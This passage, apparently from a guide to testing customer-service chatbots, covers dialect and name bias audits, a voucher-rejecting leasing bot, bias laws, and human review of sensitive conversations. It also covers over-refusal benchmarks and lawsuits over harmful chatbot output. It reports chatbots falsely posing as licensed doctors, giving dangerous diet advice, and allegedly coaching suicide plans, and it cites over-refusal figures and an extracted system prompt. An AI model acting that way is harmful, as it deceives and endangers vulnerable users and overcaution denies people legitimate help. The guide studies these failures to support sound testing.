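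Models tend to give more hostile replies to text that contains profanity, so a worse response to the original tweet might be a reaction to a swear word instead of the dialect. Comparing these pairs cannot separate the possible causes, so the models may still have been biased.

The framework that Harvey and colleagues propose has five steps:

1. Choose the chatbot and decide how to question it. The researchers typed their questions into Amazon's mobile app, so they tested the whole product, including its search of the catalogue.
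2. Collect realistic questions. They used ones that Amazon had suggested to shoppers or said shoppers were asking, such as whether a coffee maker was easy to clean.
3. Change the attribute of interest. Software called Multi-VALUE rewrote the questions in Appalachian, Chicano, African American, Indian and Singaporean English, and the researchers kept the standard American originals as a sixth variety. They also made each version progressively less formal by removing capitals, then punctuation, and finally adding typos.
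4. Collect the answers. They used a new account and cleared the chat history after each question. Rufus gave the same answer when they repeated a question, so they asked each one once.
5. Evaluate the answers. They marked by hand whether each answer was incorrect and whether it was "unsure", meaning that Rufus asked for clarification or said it lacked the information.

The audit used 720 distinct prompts, 30 for each combination of the six varieties of English and four levels of formality. Rufus gave unsure answers significantly more often to questions in Indian or Singaporean English than to those in standard American English. It gave incorrect answers significantly more often to questions in African American, Indian or Singaporean English. All these differences had p-values below 0.01, and the researchers used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to correct for multiple comparisons.

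Typos made the gaps wider. Rufus often interpreted misspelled questions in standard English correctly, but it was worse at this in the other dialects. Among the prompts with typos, the difference in incorrect answers between Singaporean and standard English was significant at the 5% level.

Speakers of African American and Singaporean English often leave out the verb "to be", which linguists call the zero copula, and this caused a large share of the problems. When the researchers included the verb in a question about a specific product, as in "Is this jacket machine washable?", Rufus answered incorrectly 6% of the time (6 of 108 prompts). When they left it out, as in "This jacket machine washable?", Rufus failed 69% of the time (25 of 36) because it searched for other products instead of answering the question.

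The finding about the missing verb is the most useful part of the audit for a company because engineers can fix the problem it identifies. The gap is also large enough to be convincing despite the small sample. The overall comparisons are less precise. With 30 prompts for each combination of dialect and formality, the audit could easily have missed a gap of a few percentage points, so the lack of a significant result for Appalachian or Chicano English does not show that Rufus served their speakers equally well.

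The conversion software is another reason for caution about those two dialects. Multi-VALUE uses a database of 235 features across 51 varieties of English. It always inserts features that linguists consider obligatory, and inserts others 60% or 30% of the time, depending on how common they are. The database lists 76 features that occur at least rarely in Appalachian English, but only 32 in Chicano English. Many "Chicano" questions were therefore identical to the originals, while some "Appalachian" ones contained so many changes that the researchers judged the meaning lost and regenerated them.

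The software changes grammar and some spelling that reflects pronunciation, but not vocabulary, and it works only in English. Native speakers had checked its output for the other dialects in the audit, but not for Singaporean English. Harvey and colleagues therefore say that such an audit is evidence of bias against text written in a dialect, which is not quite the same as bias against the people who speak it. They would prefer to collect questions from real speakers, though this is expensive. They advise against using a language model to rewrite the questions, because models exaggerate dialects.

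A company auditing its own chatbot has no reason to use a copy, but outsiders who cannot send a chatbot automated questions could test one. The researchers built a copy of Rufus by giving OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini a system prompt that someone claimed to have extracted from Rufus. They sent it 1,620 prompts and found the same general pattern. On identical prompts, the copy and the real Rufus agreed more than 90% of the time on whether to express uncertainty, but two chatbots that rarely express uncertainty will agree most of the time anyway. The researchers also could not test whether the copy's answers were correct, because it had no access to Amazon's product pages.

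### Names, languages and disabilities

In *What's in a Name?* (2024), Haim, Salinas and Nyarko varied names instead of dialects. They asked language models for advice about named people, such as how much to offer someone for a bicycle. The advice tended to be less favourable for names associated with women or racial minorities, and least favourable for names associated with Black women. The gaps largely disappeared when the question included a relevant figure to start from. A shop could therefore give its chatbot a fixed scale for goodwill payments, so that the model does not have to estimate an amount.

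In 2024, OpenAI tested whether users' names affected ChatGPT's answers. It found no difference in overall quality between answers to users whose names suggested different genders or races. Fewer than 1% of the differences it did find reflected a harmful stereotype. OpenAI used a language model to identify stereotypes, and the model agreed with people more than 90% of the time about gender but less often about race. ChatGPT has so many users that even a very low rate could affect many people. The study offers little evidence about bias in refunds, because ChatGPT does not decide who gets one.

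The furniture shop can compare its chatbot's performance across languages by having fluent speakers translate the test questions and score the replies against the same reference answers. It should translate its safety tests too, because safeguards that work in one language do not always work in another.

Disability requires a different standard, because equal treatment may not be enough. Suppose a customer writes that she uses a wheelchair and asks how to return a bookcase. A chatbot that gives her the standard instruction to bring it to the warehouse would pass a test that requires only identical answers. But British and American law can require a business to adjust its service for disabled customers, so the right reply may be an offer to collect the bookcase. Testers have to decide in advance which differences are appropriate, preferably with advice from disabled customers. They can also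 ask those customers to show how the chat window works with a screen reader, which a list of test questions won't reveal.

### The leasing chatbot and the voucher holders

A chatbot that gives everyone the same answer can lead to a discrimination claim, as a housing case in Illinois shows. Elizabeth Richardson, who is Black, wanted to rent a flat at Northgate Crossing Apartments in the Chicago suburb of Wheeling. She had a Housing Choice Voucher (often called Section 8), a federal subsidy that helps people on low incomes rent from private landlords. The landlord's chatbot, which presented itself as a leasing assistant, replied that the company did not accept vouchers.

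Richardson complained to Open Communities, a local fair housing organisation, which investigated. Richardson and Open Communities sued in federal court on 25 September 2023. The defendants included Harbor Group Management, the property manager, and PERQ Software, which supplied the chatbot. When it announced the lawsuit, Open Communities accused them of using "preprogrammed" conversational AI to detect voucher holders and tell them about a blanket ban. The chatbot gave this reply to people who had started on the property website Trulia, according to The Daily Northwestern's *Illinois housing management companies to settle with Open Communities* (2024).

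The federal Fair Housing Act prohibits racial discrimination but does not mention vouchers, so the plaintiffs had to connect vouchers to race. The Daily Northwestern's *Open Communities lawsuit alleges racial, income-based housing discrimination* (2023) cites Open Communities' figure that 78% of voucher recipients in Illinois are Black. Black people make up about 14% of the state's population, so a ban on vouchers would exclude them far more often than others. Illinois law offered a more direct claim, because since 2023 it has prohibited landlords from rejecting people over their source of income.

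The case settled in January 2024, so no court decided whether the chatbot's replies were unlawful. According to Open Communities, the defendants agreed not to reject applicants solely because of their source of income and to accept two years of monitoring. They also agreed to a policy review and to training for employees nationwide. The parties kept the financial terms confidential.

Evanston Now's *Fair housing group wins voucher discrimination settlement* reports that PERQ also agreed not to supply any client with a leasing bot that violates the Fair Housing Act by automatically rejecting voucher holders. Harbor, the landlord, agreed to report its voucher applications and denials in Illinois and seven other states. Open Communities could use those figures to see whether the denials continued, even if the chatbot's wording improved.

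If the allegations are right, the chatbot accurately stated the landlord's policy. It would also have passed a perturbation test that varied applicants' names, since Black and white voucher holders would have received the same rejection. The fault was in the policy, which would still have been unlawful if a human leasing agent had applied it. A company can find such a fault only by examining the rule itself or comparing how many people in each group it excludes.

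Landlords' other software can create the same risk. In July 2026 the National Fair Housing Alliance (2026) announced a settlement with Tenant Turner, whose software lets people schedule visits to rental properties. Before the settlement, Tenant Turner had removed functions that could identify or filter out people with vouchers.

### Which laws require a bias audit

American laws on biased AI mostly concern decisions with serious consequences, such as hiring. The audit requirements below do not cover a chatbot that only answers questions about furniture returns, but ordinary discrimination law still applies to it.

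| Law | What it covers | Is a bias audit required? | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City Local Law 144 | Tools that screen people for jobs or promotion | Yes, by an independent auditor | In force, but poorly enforced |
| Illinois HB 3773 | AI in employment decisions | No, but discriminatory use is unlawful | In force since January 2026 |
| Colorado SB 24-205 | AI in consequential decisions | It required steps to prevent discrimination | Replaced before it took effect |
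| Colorado SB 26-189 | Automated tools in consequential decisions | No, it relies mainly on notice | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

New York City's law comes closest to requiring a true audit. Employers must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool, as Hogan Lovells' *United States of America* explains. The audit divides each group's selection rate by that of the most often selected group, a ratio like the one above. The law would not cover a shop's customer service chatbot, but it could cover a recruitment chatbot that screened applicants. In December 2025 the state's comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective", partly because of how officials handled complaints, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

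Colorado's 2024 act would have required companies using AI for important decisions to take steps against algorithmic discrimination. A federal court blocked enforcement in April 2026, and the governor signed a replacement the following month that focuses mainly on notice (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). The state was still drafting the detailed rules in October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for at least another year to comply. The draft rules also cover a separate Colorado act on conversational AI services.

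The EU AI Act similarly applies its rules on examining data for bias to "high-risk" systems, which include tools for recruitment and for assessing people's creditworthiness. Answering questions about returns is not a high-risk use. A shop should check again before it lets its chatbot decide which customers may pay in instalments, because that is a decision about credit.

### Whether correcting bias distorts the answers

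In July 2026 the FTC suggested that some corrections for bias could deceive consumers. Its proposed *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) was open for public comment until 31 July. By early December the FTC did not appear to have adopted a final version.

The FTC starts from the idea that AI companies have led users to expect accurate answers. According to Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), a company may therefore be deceiving users if it secretly steers its system towards an objective they did not choose and would not expect, for example by altering factual answers to correct what it sees as historical injustices. Ordinary hallucinations do not count as deception, because they result from the limits of the technology. Arnold & Porter warn that the policy could also affect companies that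 adapt and deploy someone else's model.

The FTC applies the argument to state laws as well. According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement*, it fears that Colorado's law could pressure companies to suppress a correct result to avoid unequal outcomes between groups. The FTC's view is that obeying such a law would not be a defence to a charge of deception, and that federal law would override state law where the two conflict.

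Civil rights and consumer groups reply that bias causes inaccuracy. NCLC's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* argues that testing for bias and removing it make systems more accurate. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *AI Policy Statement, Matter No. P264200* (2026) adds that the FTC cites no documented case in which a company's efforts to obey civil rights or AI laws deceived a consumer. The statement also considers it bizarre that a company might be accused of deception for fixing a tenant-screening system that accepts white applicants and rejects similarly situated Black ones.

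The tenant example is weaker than it looks, because the FTC could agree that rejecting equally qualified applicants is inaccurate. For the same reason, the dispute has little bearing on quality-of-service harm. The furniture shop's return period is 30 days whatever dialect the customer uses. If the chatbot gets better at interpreting questions that omit the verb "to be", it will give more correct answers, so it becomes fairer without losing accuracy.

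The two goals can conflict when a system makes predictions about people. Suppose the shop uses AI to identify false damage claims, and its records show that 2% of claims in one district and 6% in another were false. If the records are right, a perfectly accurate system would reject claims at those rates. To equalize the rates, the shop would have to pay some false claims or reject some honest ones, so the FTC's concern is real. But if staff had investigated claims from the second district three times as often, the records could show the same figures even though customers in both districts were equally honest. A system that scored well against those records would mainly be reproducing the staff's suspicions. The shop therefore needs to check how it established the "correct" answers before it can tell which side's argument applies.

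If the records are sound, setting different standards for each group would be risky, because treating customers differently because of race is direct discrimination. The shop would do better to look for evidence, such as photographs of the damage, that predicts false claims without relying on where people live.

The legal objections to the FTC's proposal do not depend on this question. EPIC's *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026) argues that complying with state AI laws is not deceptive, and that only Congress can override those laws and has repeatedly declined to do so. Arnold & Porter expects companies to object that "accuracy" and "ideological objectives" are too vague, and that choices about a model's output are protected speech.

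The FTC accepts that a company can avoid deception by telling users what its system aims to do, if the notice is prominent enough to change what they expect. A line in the terms of service may not be enough. Arnold & Porter say it is unclear whether a company could simply state that it designs its outputs to comply with the law, including discrimination law.

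## Sensitive topics and human review

The furniture shop's chatbot could pass its accuracy, injection and bias tests and still send a returns form to a widow who has just written that she no longer sees the point of anything. Reference answers are little help in judging replies to a message like hers, so companies have people judge them and sometimes take over the conversation. People are slow and expensive, and they make mistakes too, so a company has to decide which conversations need them and check how well they do the job.

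### Which topics are sensitive

A topic is sensitive if a wrong answer could do serious or irreversible harm, or if competent people disagree about the right answer.

| Topic | Could a wrong answer do serious harm? | Do competent people disagree? |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | Yes, the customer could die | Yes, clinicians often rate the same reply differently |
| Medical questions | Yes, if the answer delays treatment | Sometimes |
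| Legal questions | Yes, a missed deadline can end a claim | Often, because so much depends on the facts |
| Debt | Yes, the customer could lose her home | Yes, for example about when to choose bankruptcy |
| Bereavement | Rarely, unless the customer is at risk | Yes, about tone and how far to bend the rules |
| Complaints of discrimination | Sometimes, if the customer gives up a valid claim | Yes, about whether anyone discriminated |

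The two tests call for different remedies. If a parent asks whether she can leave a chest of drawers unfixed to the wall, a wrong answer could kill a child, but no competent person disputes the right answer, so the shop can write it in advance and have its software insert it. If a customer complains that the delivery crew insulted her because she is Black, a person needs to find out what happened before the shop apologises or denies it.

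Some messages are borderline, such as "My back is killing me and I can't go on like this. Which mattress should I get?" Nearly everyone who writes this just has a sore back. The question is partly medical, but the wrong mattress will probably do no lasting harm. The chatbot can compare mattresses without promising a cure, suggest seeing a doctor if the pain continues, and ask whether the customer meant only their back. If the customer says they want to die, the chatbot should transfer them to a person at once.

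### Three jobs for people

| Job | Who does it | What they see | What they decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating before launch | Clinicians, debt advisers, lawyers or senior service staff | Test conversations | Whether each reply is acceptable |
| Reviewing logs | Trained staff or an outside firm | A sample of past conversations, without names and addresses | Whether the chatbot coped, and what to change |
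| Handover | Service staff, with a specialist on call | The live conversation and the customer's account | What to do for this customer now |

Experts who rate test conversations can judge only the situations that someone thought to write. Short scripts are the easiest to write, but they may miss the worst failures. OpenAI has acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards are more reliable in short exchanges, and that the chatbot may correctly mention a suicide hotline at first but respond less safely many messages later. OpenAI notes in a later post that signs of danger can also be spread across messages that look ordinary individually. Some test conversations should therefore be long, with a customer who only hints at her state of mind.

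Raters also get tired, especially when they read about distress for hours. The shop can limit session length and mix in conversations that a rater has already scored, to see whether the scores change.

The conversations that log reviewers most need to see are very rare. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The share is probably much lower at a furniture shop, because people confide in ChatGPT more than in a shop's chatbot. If ten of the shop's 50,000 monthly conversations involve such a risk, a random sample of 500 has only about a 10% chance of including any of them. The shop therefore needs a second sample, selected by software that looks for worrying language. It should report the results of that sample separately, because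 these conversations are not typical.

Log review reduces customers' privacy, since those who mention an illness to a chatbot may not expect an employee to read about it. Removing names and addresses helps, although a determined reader can sometimes still work out who wrote the message. Log review is meant to find faults in the chatbot, and it usually happens days too late to help the customer.

People in all three jobs may defer to the machine. After seeing 300 conversations marked "safe" by a model judge, a reviewer may hardly read the next one. The shop can hide the judge's verdict until the reviewer has given their own, or plant some wrong verdicts and count how many the reviewer corrects. At handover, an employee who reads the chatbot's summary, "customer wants to return a bed", may send the widow the same form again, so the screen should show her own words first.

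A handover also fails if no staff are available, so the chatbot should then give the number of a crisis line immediately instead of promising that someone will reply soon. Staff who receive one such conversation a year will forget their training, so they need brief on-screen instructions and a specialist they can call. Because a furniture shop is not a crisis service, its employee should respond kindly, pass on the crisis line's number, call the emergency services if the danger seems immediate, and leave the customer's furniture query until later.

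OpenAI goes further with a feature, announced in May 2026, that lets adults nominate a trusted person. The company may notify that person if automated systems and trained reviewers detect a serious risk of self-harm (quoted in Rinkerman, 2026, *Allegedly Injurious Chatbot Output In Civil And Criminal Contexts*). A shop usually has no such contact for a customer, only a delivery address.

### The withdrawal of Tessa

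In May 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity, was about to close its helpline but planned to keep offering a chatbot called Tessa. Sharon Maxwell, an activist who had recovered from an eating disorder, tried Tessa and published replies that advised her to lose weight and count calories. This advice is common on diet websites but can be dangerous for someone with an eating disorder. The charity took Tessa offline almost immediately.

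Researchers had tested an earlier version of Tessa in a randomised trial of 700 women and found that it reduced their concerns about weight and shape. That version used only replies that people had written in advance. The firm that ran the chatbot later added generative AI, and the charity said nobody had consulted it about the change. The trial was good evidence about the earlier version, which the charity no longer offered.

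The charity's chief executive said that more than 2,500 people had used Tessa without the charity seeing such replies. This is reassuring only if someone who knew about eating disorders read a fair number of the conversations, because a general reviewer might well have thought the diet advice was helpful.

### Whether reviewers agree

If two qualified people often disagree about which replies are unsafe, a score based on one of them means little. Suppose two raters each read the same 100 conversations from the shop's test:

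| | Rater B: unsafe | Rater B: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A: unsafe | 8 | 6 | 14 |
| Rater A: safe | 6 | 80 | 86 |

They agree on 88 of the 100, which sounds good. But most of the conversations are plainly safe, so even careless raters would often agree. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) ÷ (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. Each rater called 14% of the conversations unsafe. If they had chosen at random at that rate, they would both have said "unsafe" 0.14 × 0.14 = 2.0% of the time and "safe" 0.86 × 0.86 = 74.0% of the time, so p_e is about 0.76. Kappa is therefore (0.88 − 0.76) ÷ (1 − 0.76), or about 0.50. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

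The low kappa reflects real disagreement about which conversations are unsafe. Of the 14 conversations that rater A called unsafe, rater B agreed about only eight. The chatbot's failure rate is 8% if the shop counts only the conversations that both raters called unsafe, and 20% if it counts those that at least one rater called unsafe. The shop has to choose which way to count before it sees the scores.

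Kappa also depends on how common unsafe replies are. If each rater had called half the conversations unsafe, the same 88% agreement would give a kappa of 0.76. A single pass mark for kappa therefore makes little sense, and testers should publish the whole table and discuss the 12 disagreements. If one rater accepts any reply that includes a hotline number while the other expects a handover as well, clearer instructions will help. If both understand the instructions and still disagree, a third expert can decide, but testers should still report the disagreement in the results.

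OpenAI's 2025 evaluation shows how much clinicians can differ. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies to serious mental health conversations. They found 39–52% fewer undesired replies from a new GPT-5 model than from the older GPT-4o, but agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time, which OpenAI described as "fair" reliability. If each clinician called half of the replies undesirable, that range would correspond to a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.42–0.54. If each called only a fifth undesirable, kappa would be 0.09–0.28.

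Raters can agree more when they have more precise questions to answer. In 2026 Spring Health, an American mental health company, published a validation of VERA-MH, its test of how chatbots respond to suicide risk. Clinicians used a detailed scoring guide to rate simulated conversations, and their chance-corrected agreement was 0.77. An AI judge using the same guide reached 0.81 against the clinicians' consensus. The higher figure does not show that the judge is better than a clinician, because a consensus is easier to match than one person's ratings. Conversations with real customers may also be harder to rate than simulated ones.

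Model judges have also done well on broader health questions. OpenAI compared a GPT-4.1 judge's verdicts with those of physicians for HealthBench, a test it built with 262 physicians in 2025. In five of seven subject areas, the judge's verdicts matched physicians' verdicts more closely than the average physician's did. A shop can reasonably use a judge to screen thousands of conversations if it calibrates the judge as it would for accuracy tests and has people read the worrying ones.

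A company should not present an automated judge's results as clinicians' findings. In OpenAI's automated test of conversations about severe mental health problems, compliance with the desired behaviour rose from 27% for the previous GPT-5 to 92% for the new model, so failures fell by almost 90%. Clinicians who compared the new model with GPT-4o found a 39% fall in failures. Because the baselines differ, the gap does not prove that the automated judge was too generous, but quoting only the larger improvement would give a misleading impression of what the clinicians found.

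### Missed and needless handovers

Overall accuracy is as misleading for handovers as raw agreement is for raters. If ten of 50,000 conversations need a handover, a chatbot that never hands over makes the right choice 99.98% of the time and misses all ten. Two other measures are more useful:

- Missed handovers = conversations that needed a person but did not reach one ÷ all conversations that needed one
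- Needless handovers = conversations that reached a person without needing one ÷ all conversations handed over

Suppose a detector catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest, or about 250 conversations. About 97% of its handovers are then unnecessary, for the same reason that most messages blocked by an injection filter are legitimate. At four minutes each, the unnecessary handovers would take staff about 17 hours a month, which seems worthwhile to reach nine people in danger. At a false alarm rate of 5%, they would take about 170 hours, and staff would probably start to skim them.

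Ten real cases a month are too few to measure missed handovers precisely, and the shop knows only about the cases it finds. It therefore needs a test set with perhaps 200 messages that should go to a person, written with experts' help. Two people should decide independently which messages belong in it, and the shop can calculate kappa for their decisions too. It should also record how many messages passed between the first warning sign and the handover, because a transfer is too late if the customer has already asked for help four times.

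The shop should keep separate figures for each handover reason, because a discrimination complaint can usually wait until the morning but a threat of suicide cannot.

### Undesirable content and excessive refusal

IMDA recommends measuring how often each type of undesirable content appears, how easily a user can elicit it, and whether the chatbot has become too cautious to help. Testers begin with plain requests, because a chatbot that insults customers unprovoked is worse than one that does so only after a user has tried for an hour. They then try leading questions and attacks. They should report results for each kind of prompt separately, because a combined score would depend mostly on how many attacks they included.

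Ready-made tests cover only part of this. For content that is harmful or illegal in Western countries, IMDA recommends AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry group MLCommons. In January 2026 it was still developing equivalents for Singapore and Southeast Asia, because what counts as offensive or illegal varies between countries. No public benchmark would include a furniture shop's own rules, such as a ban on commenting about competitors' safety records.

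Testers measure excessive refusal with harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. XSTest, published in 2023, has 250 safe prompts, such as how to "kill" a computer program, and 200 unsafe ones for contrast. In the original study, Meta's Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the safe prompts. Newer models make this mistake much less often, but a shop can bring the problem back by adding a crude filter. The shop's own test might include questions about how to get blood out of a mattress or which knife will open the packaging.

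As with injection filters, the shop has to weigh the dangerous messages a stricter filter catches against the harmless ones it turns away. It can accept more needless refusals if the chatbot offers to connect the customer with staff, which takes her a few minutes, than if it only says "I can't discuss this" and leaves her without help.

An unnecessary crisis response can also hurt. A man who writes that his wife has died and asks to cancel her order wants it cancelled, with a word of sympathy. A chatbot that sends him suicide prevention advice is responding to the mention of death rather than to what he wrote.

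### Garcia and the claims that followed

Chatbot failures on sensitive topics can kill people, so the claims differ greatly from Moffatt's over an air fare. The best-known case concerns Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida who formed an intense attachment to a chatbot on Character.AI, an app where users talk to fictional characters. He died by suicide in 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, which developed the app, and Google, which she said had contributed technology to it.

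On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of the claims. The companies argued that the app was a service, which would have ruled out product liability. Under product liability, a manufacturer can have to pay for injuries from a defective product even if it was careful. The judge treated the app as a product, but only for claims about defects in the app itself "rather than ideas or expressions within the app" (quoted in Rinkerman). Missing safeguards would count as such defects. She also found that Garcia had adequately alleged negligence, a failure to warn, and deception by characters that claimed to be real people or therapists. She was not prepared to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech under the First Amendment.

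The ruling decided only that the case could continue. The companies settled it before trial in January 2026, together with other families' suits. The court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the terms, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Fortune (2026) found no admission of liability in the filings.

Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) places Garcia in a line of cases, beginning with social media, in which courts examine design features instead of content. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* explains that in March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features, although the court had not extended product liability to the platforms. Injured users may therefore win without proving that software is a product, but they then have to prove negligence.

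Plaintiffs have since sued over general-purpose assistants as well. Tech Justice Law Project's *Case Update* reports that California has coordinated several suits over OpenAI's GPT-4o model in one San Francisco court. Another suit concerns Google's Gemini on school-issued laptops. A couple say the chatbot coached their 13-year-old daughter's suicide plan (Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot*).

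Human review is central to a case about a mass shooting at Florida State University. Vandana Joshi, whose husband was killed, alleges that the gunman discussed his plans with ChatGPT for months and that OpenAI should have built a system that alerted a person. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI replies that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn. In October 2026 Joshi argued that the First Amendment does not protect the company (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). If she wins on the duty to warn, companies that run chatbots may have to consider whether a person should watch for threats to outsiders as well as to customers.

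State governments are relying more on consumer protection law. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight other states followed on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) write in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the eight states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims that its products were safe.

### Practising medicine or law without a licence

Most jurisdictions let only licensed people practise medicine or law. On 1 May 2026, Pennsylvania sued Character Technologies over chatbots that posed as doctors. The law firm Dechert describes the main example, a user-created character called Emilie, which allegedly offered psychiatric assessments, claimed seven years of practice and gave a false Pennsylvania licence number. Users had interacted with it more than 45,000 times. The state seeks an injunction under a statute that forbids anyone without a licence from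 presenting themselves as a doctor. The Hamm case differs because it involved false specialist titles for real doctors rather than a chatbot claiming to be a doctor.

A chatbot may cause legal problems even if it never claims to hold a licence. In March 2026 Nippon Life Insurance Company of America (2026) sued OpenAI in Illinois for $10.3 million, accusing it of practising law without a licence, interfering with a contract and abusing the legal process. Graciela Dela Torre had settled a disability claim, and her lawyer told her she could not reopen it. She asked ChatGPT whether he had "gaslit" her, and it said he had. She dismissed him and, according to Nippon, used ChatGPT to help produce more than 60 court filings.

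OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a tool that helps people represent themselves and cannot have the knowledge or intent that the other two claims require. Nippon replies that the defendant is OpenAI, which trained the tool and allegedly knew about the conversations because it monitors chats. The case was still pending in October. In *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, Kalish (2026) thinks an unlicensed friend who had given the same help would clearly have broken the law. Kalish also notes that Nippon sued under a statute written for individuals, although Illinois has another that bars corporations from giving legal services. Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* argues that the real fault was in the product's design, which did not stop it from going beyond giving legal information to practicing law.

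A furniture shop can manage that distinction. Its chatbot can explain how to return a faulty table, but if a customer asks whether she could sue over it, the chatbot should refer her to an independent adviser, partly because the shop would be the defendant. Telling her "You have no legal claim" would be bad advice and could mislead her about her rights.

A pending New York bill, S7263, would make those who own, operate or deploy a chatbot, including companies like the shop, liable for substantive advice that only a licensed professional may give, according to Perkins Coie's *New York Bill Would Create Private Right of Action Against Chatbot Proprietors*. Developers that only license the technology would be exempt, and a notice that the chatbot is not human would not be a defence. The bill covers many professions, while laws in Nevada, Illinois and Tennessee are narrower, according to Dechert.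 It had not passed by June 2026, when it went to the Senate Rules Committee (LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025)).

### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive is due to apply from 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software, including software used online, as a product, which settles one issue in Garcia. An injured person must prove a defect, harm and a causal link between them, but does not have to prove carelessness. The harm can be death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological injury, or damage to property or personal data. The cost of hiring a van because of a wrong return period does not count.

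The directive makes it easier to prove a case against a company that controls all the technical evidence, because a court can order the company to disclose what is relevant and can presume a defect if it refuses. Companies cannot exclude this liability with a disclaimer or a contract term. A business that puts its own name on a product someone else made can count as the manufacturer, so a shop with an own-brand chatbot may be liable alongside its vendor. The older rules still cover products already on the market, but a substantial modification can bring a product under the new rules, and replacing a chatbot's model might count as one.

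The biggest uncertainty is whether a wrong answer is a defect in software or just wrong information. Under the directive's introductory text, information is not a product. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice applied the old rules to the case of a reader who suffered a skin reaction after an Austrian newspaper column told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. The court held that bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

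A company could make the same argument if its chatbot told a parent that a chest of drawers did not need to be attached to the wall. The parent would reply that the newspaper only printed someone's advice, whereas the chatbot's software generated its advice, and better software would have inserted the approved warning. The parent's argument seems stronger, especially if the company had tested the chatbot on this question and not corrected the fault. No court has yet decided the point under the new directive.

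### From companion chatbots to shops and banks

The cases about companion chatbots depend heavily on facts that don't apply to a shop's chatbot. Garcia alleged that the app encouraged a child's emotional dependence over many conversations. A furniture shop's customer usually wants to leave the chat as soon as she has her refund. Even if the chatbot handled her distress badly and she later died, her family would struggle to prove that a few clumsy sentences caused her death. Businesses in common-law countries also generally have no duty to rescue strangers.

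Some of the reasoning still applies. Leaving out a handover to a person is a design choice, so a court that followed Garcia could consider it separately from anything the chatbot wrote. The judge based the duty of care on the companies' alleged awareness of the risk, and a shop whose logs contain several messages from suicidal customers can no longer say that it did not expect another. A company that starts to help may also have to do so with reasonable care, which is another reason not to promise a handover when nobody is available to take it.

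Banks are more exposed to liability than shops because debt and suicidal thoughts often occur together, so a bank that uses a chatbot to discuss missed payments can foresee some of these conversations. Financial regulators may also expect more of banks. Britain's regulator, for example, requires firms to pay attention to the needs of vulnerable customers. A bank there would struggle to defend a chatbot that answered "I can't cope any more" with a demand for payment, even if no one was hurt.

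Claims about wrong advice transfer most easily to customer-facing chatbots because they don't depend on the user's attachment to the chatbot. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports a pastor's allegation that ChatGPT's inaccurate medical advice led him to delay care until he suffered a massive pulmonary embolism (a blocked lung artery). A pharmacy's or health insurer's chatbot could also give inaccurate advice in a single reply, and the customer would have more reason to trust it.

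## What a record of testing proves in a legal dispute

Suppose the furniture shop tested its chatbot carefully before launch, and the chatbot still wrongly told a customer she had 60 days to return a sofa. The test results can help the shop in court if her claim requires proof that the shop was careless. If it doesn't, testing helps only by reducing the number of false answers people can sue over.

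### Which claims depend on care

| Claim | Can careful testing defeat it? | Other effects of testing |
|---|---|---|
| Negligent misrepresentation | Yes, if it amounted to reasonable care | Shows which errors the company knew about |
| Defamation (US) | Yes, because the claimant must prove fault | Same |
| Damages for misleading consumers (Germany) | Yes, because the consumer must prove at least negligence | Same |
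| Injunction against misleading consumers (Germany) | No | Can matter if the company later breaches the order |
| FTC order against deception | No | Courts consider blame when they set civil penalties |
| Breach of contract | No | Little |
| Indirect discrimination | Not by itself | Can show whether a fairer alternative was available |
| Product liability (EU) | No | Can help to show that the product was not defective |

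Testing is worthwhile even where having taken care is no defence, because fixing the faults it finds leaves fewer wrong answers that someone could sue over. A chatbot that answers 50,000 questions a month with 96% accuracy gives 2,000 wrong answers. If testing and fixes raise its accuracy to 99%, it gives 500.

Evidence of care can also help a company after it has lost a case. The beauty clinic Aesthetify is under a court order to stop its chatbot from making false claims about specialist titles, and the Hamm court can fine it only for breaches that are its fault. If a software update brought those claims back, the clinic could use its records of testing each update to argue that it was not to blame.

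DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) suggests that courts may in effect be holding companies strictly liable for what chatbots on their own websites tell customers. That describes the Hamm injunction well, but it fits the Air Canada case less well because the tribunal found negligence. OpenAI and the Chinese developer in the Hangzhou case both won partly because they had taken steps to reduce errors. No shop or airline seems to have tried the same defence with a serious set of test results.

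### What the Hamm court expected before launch

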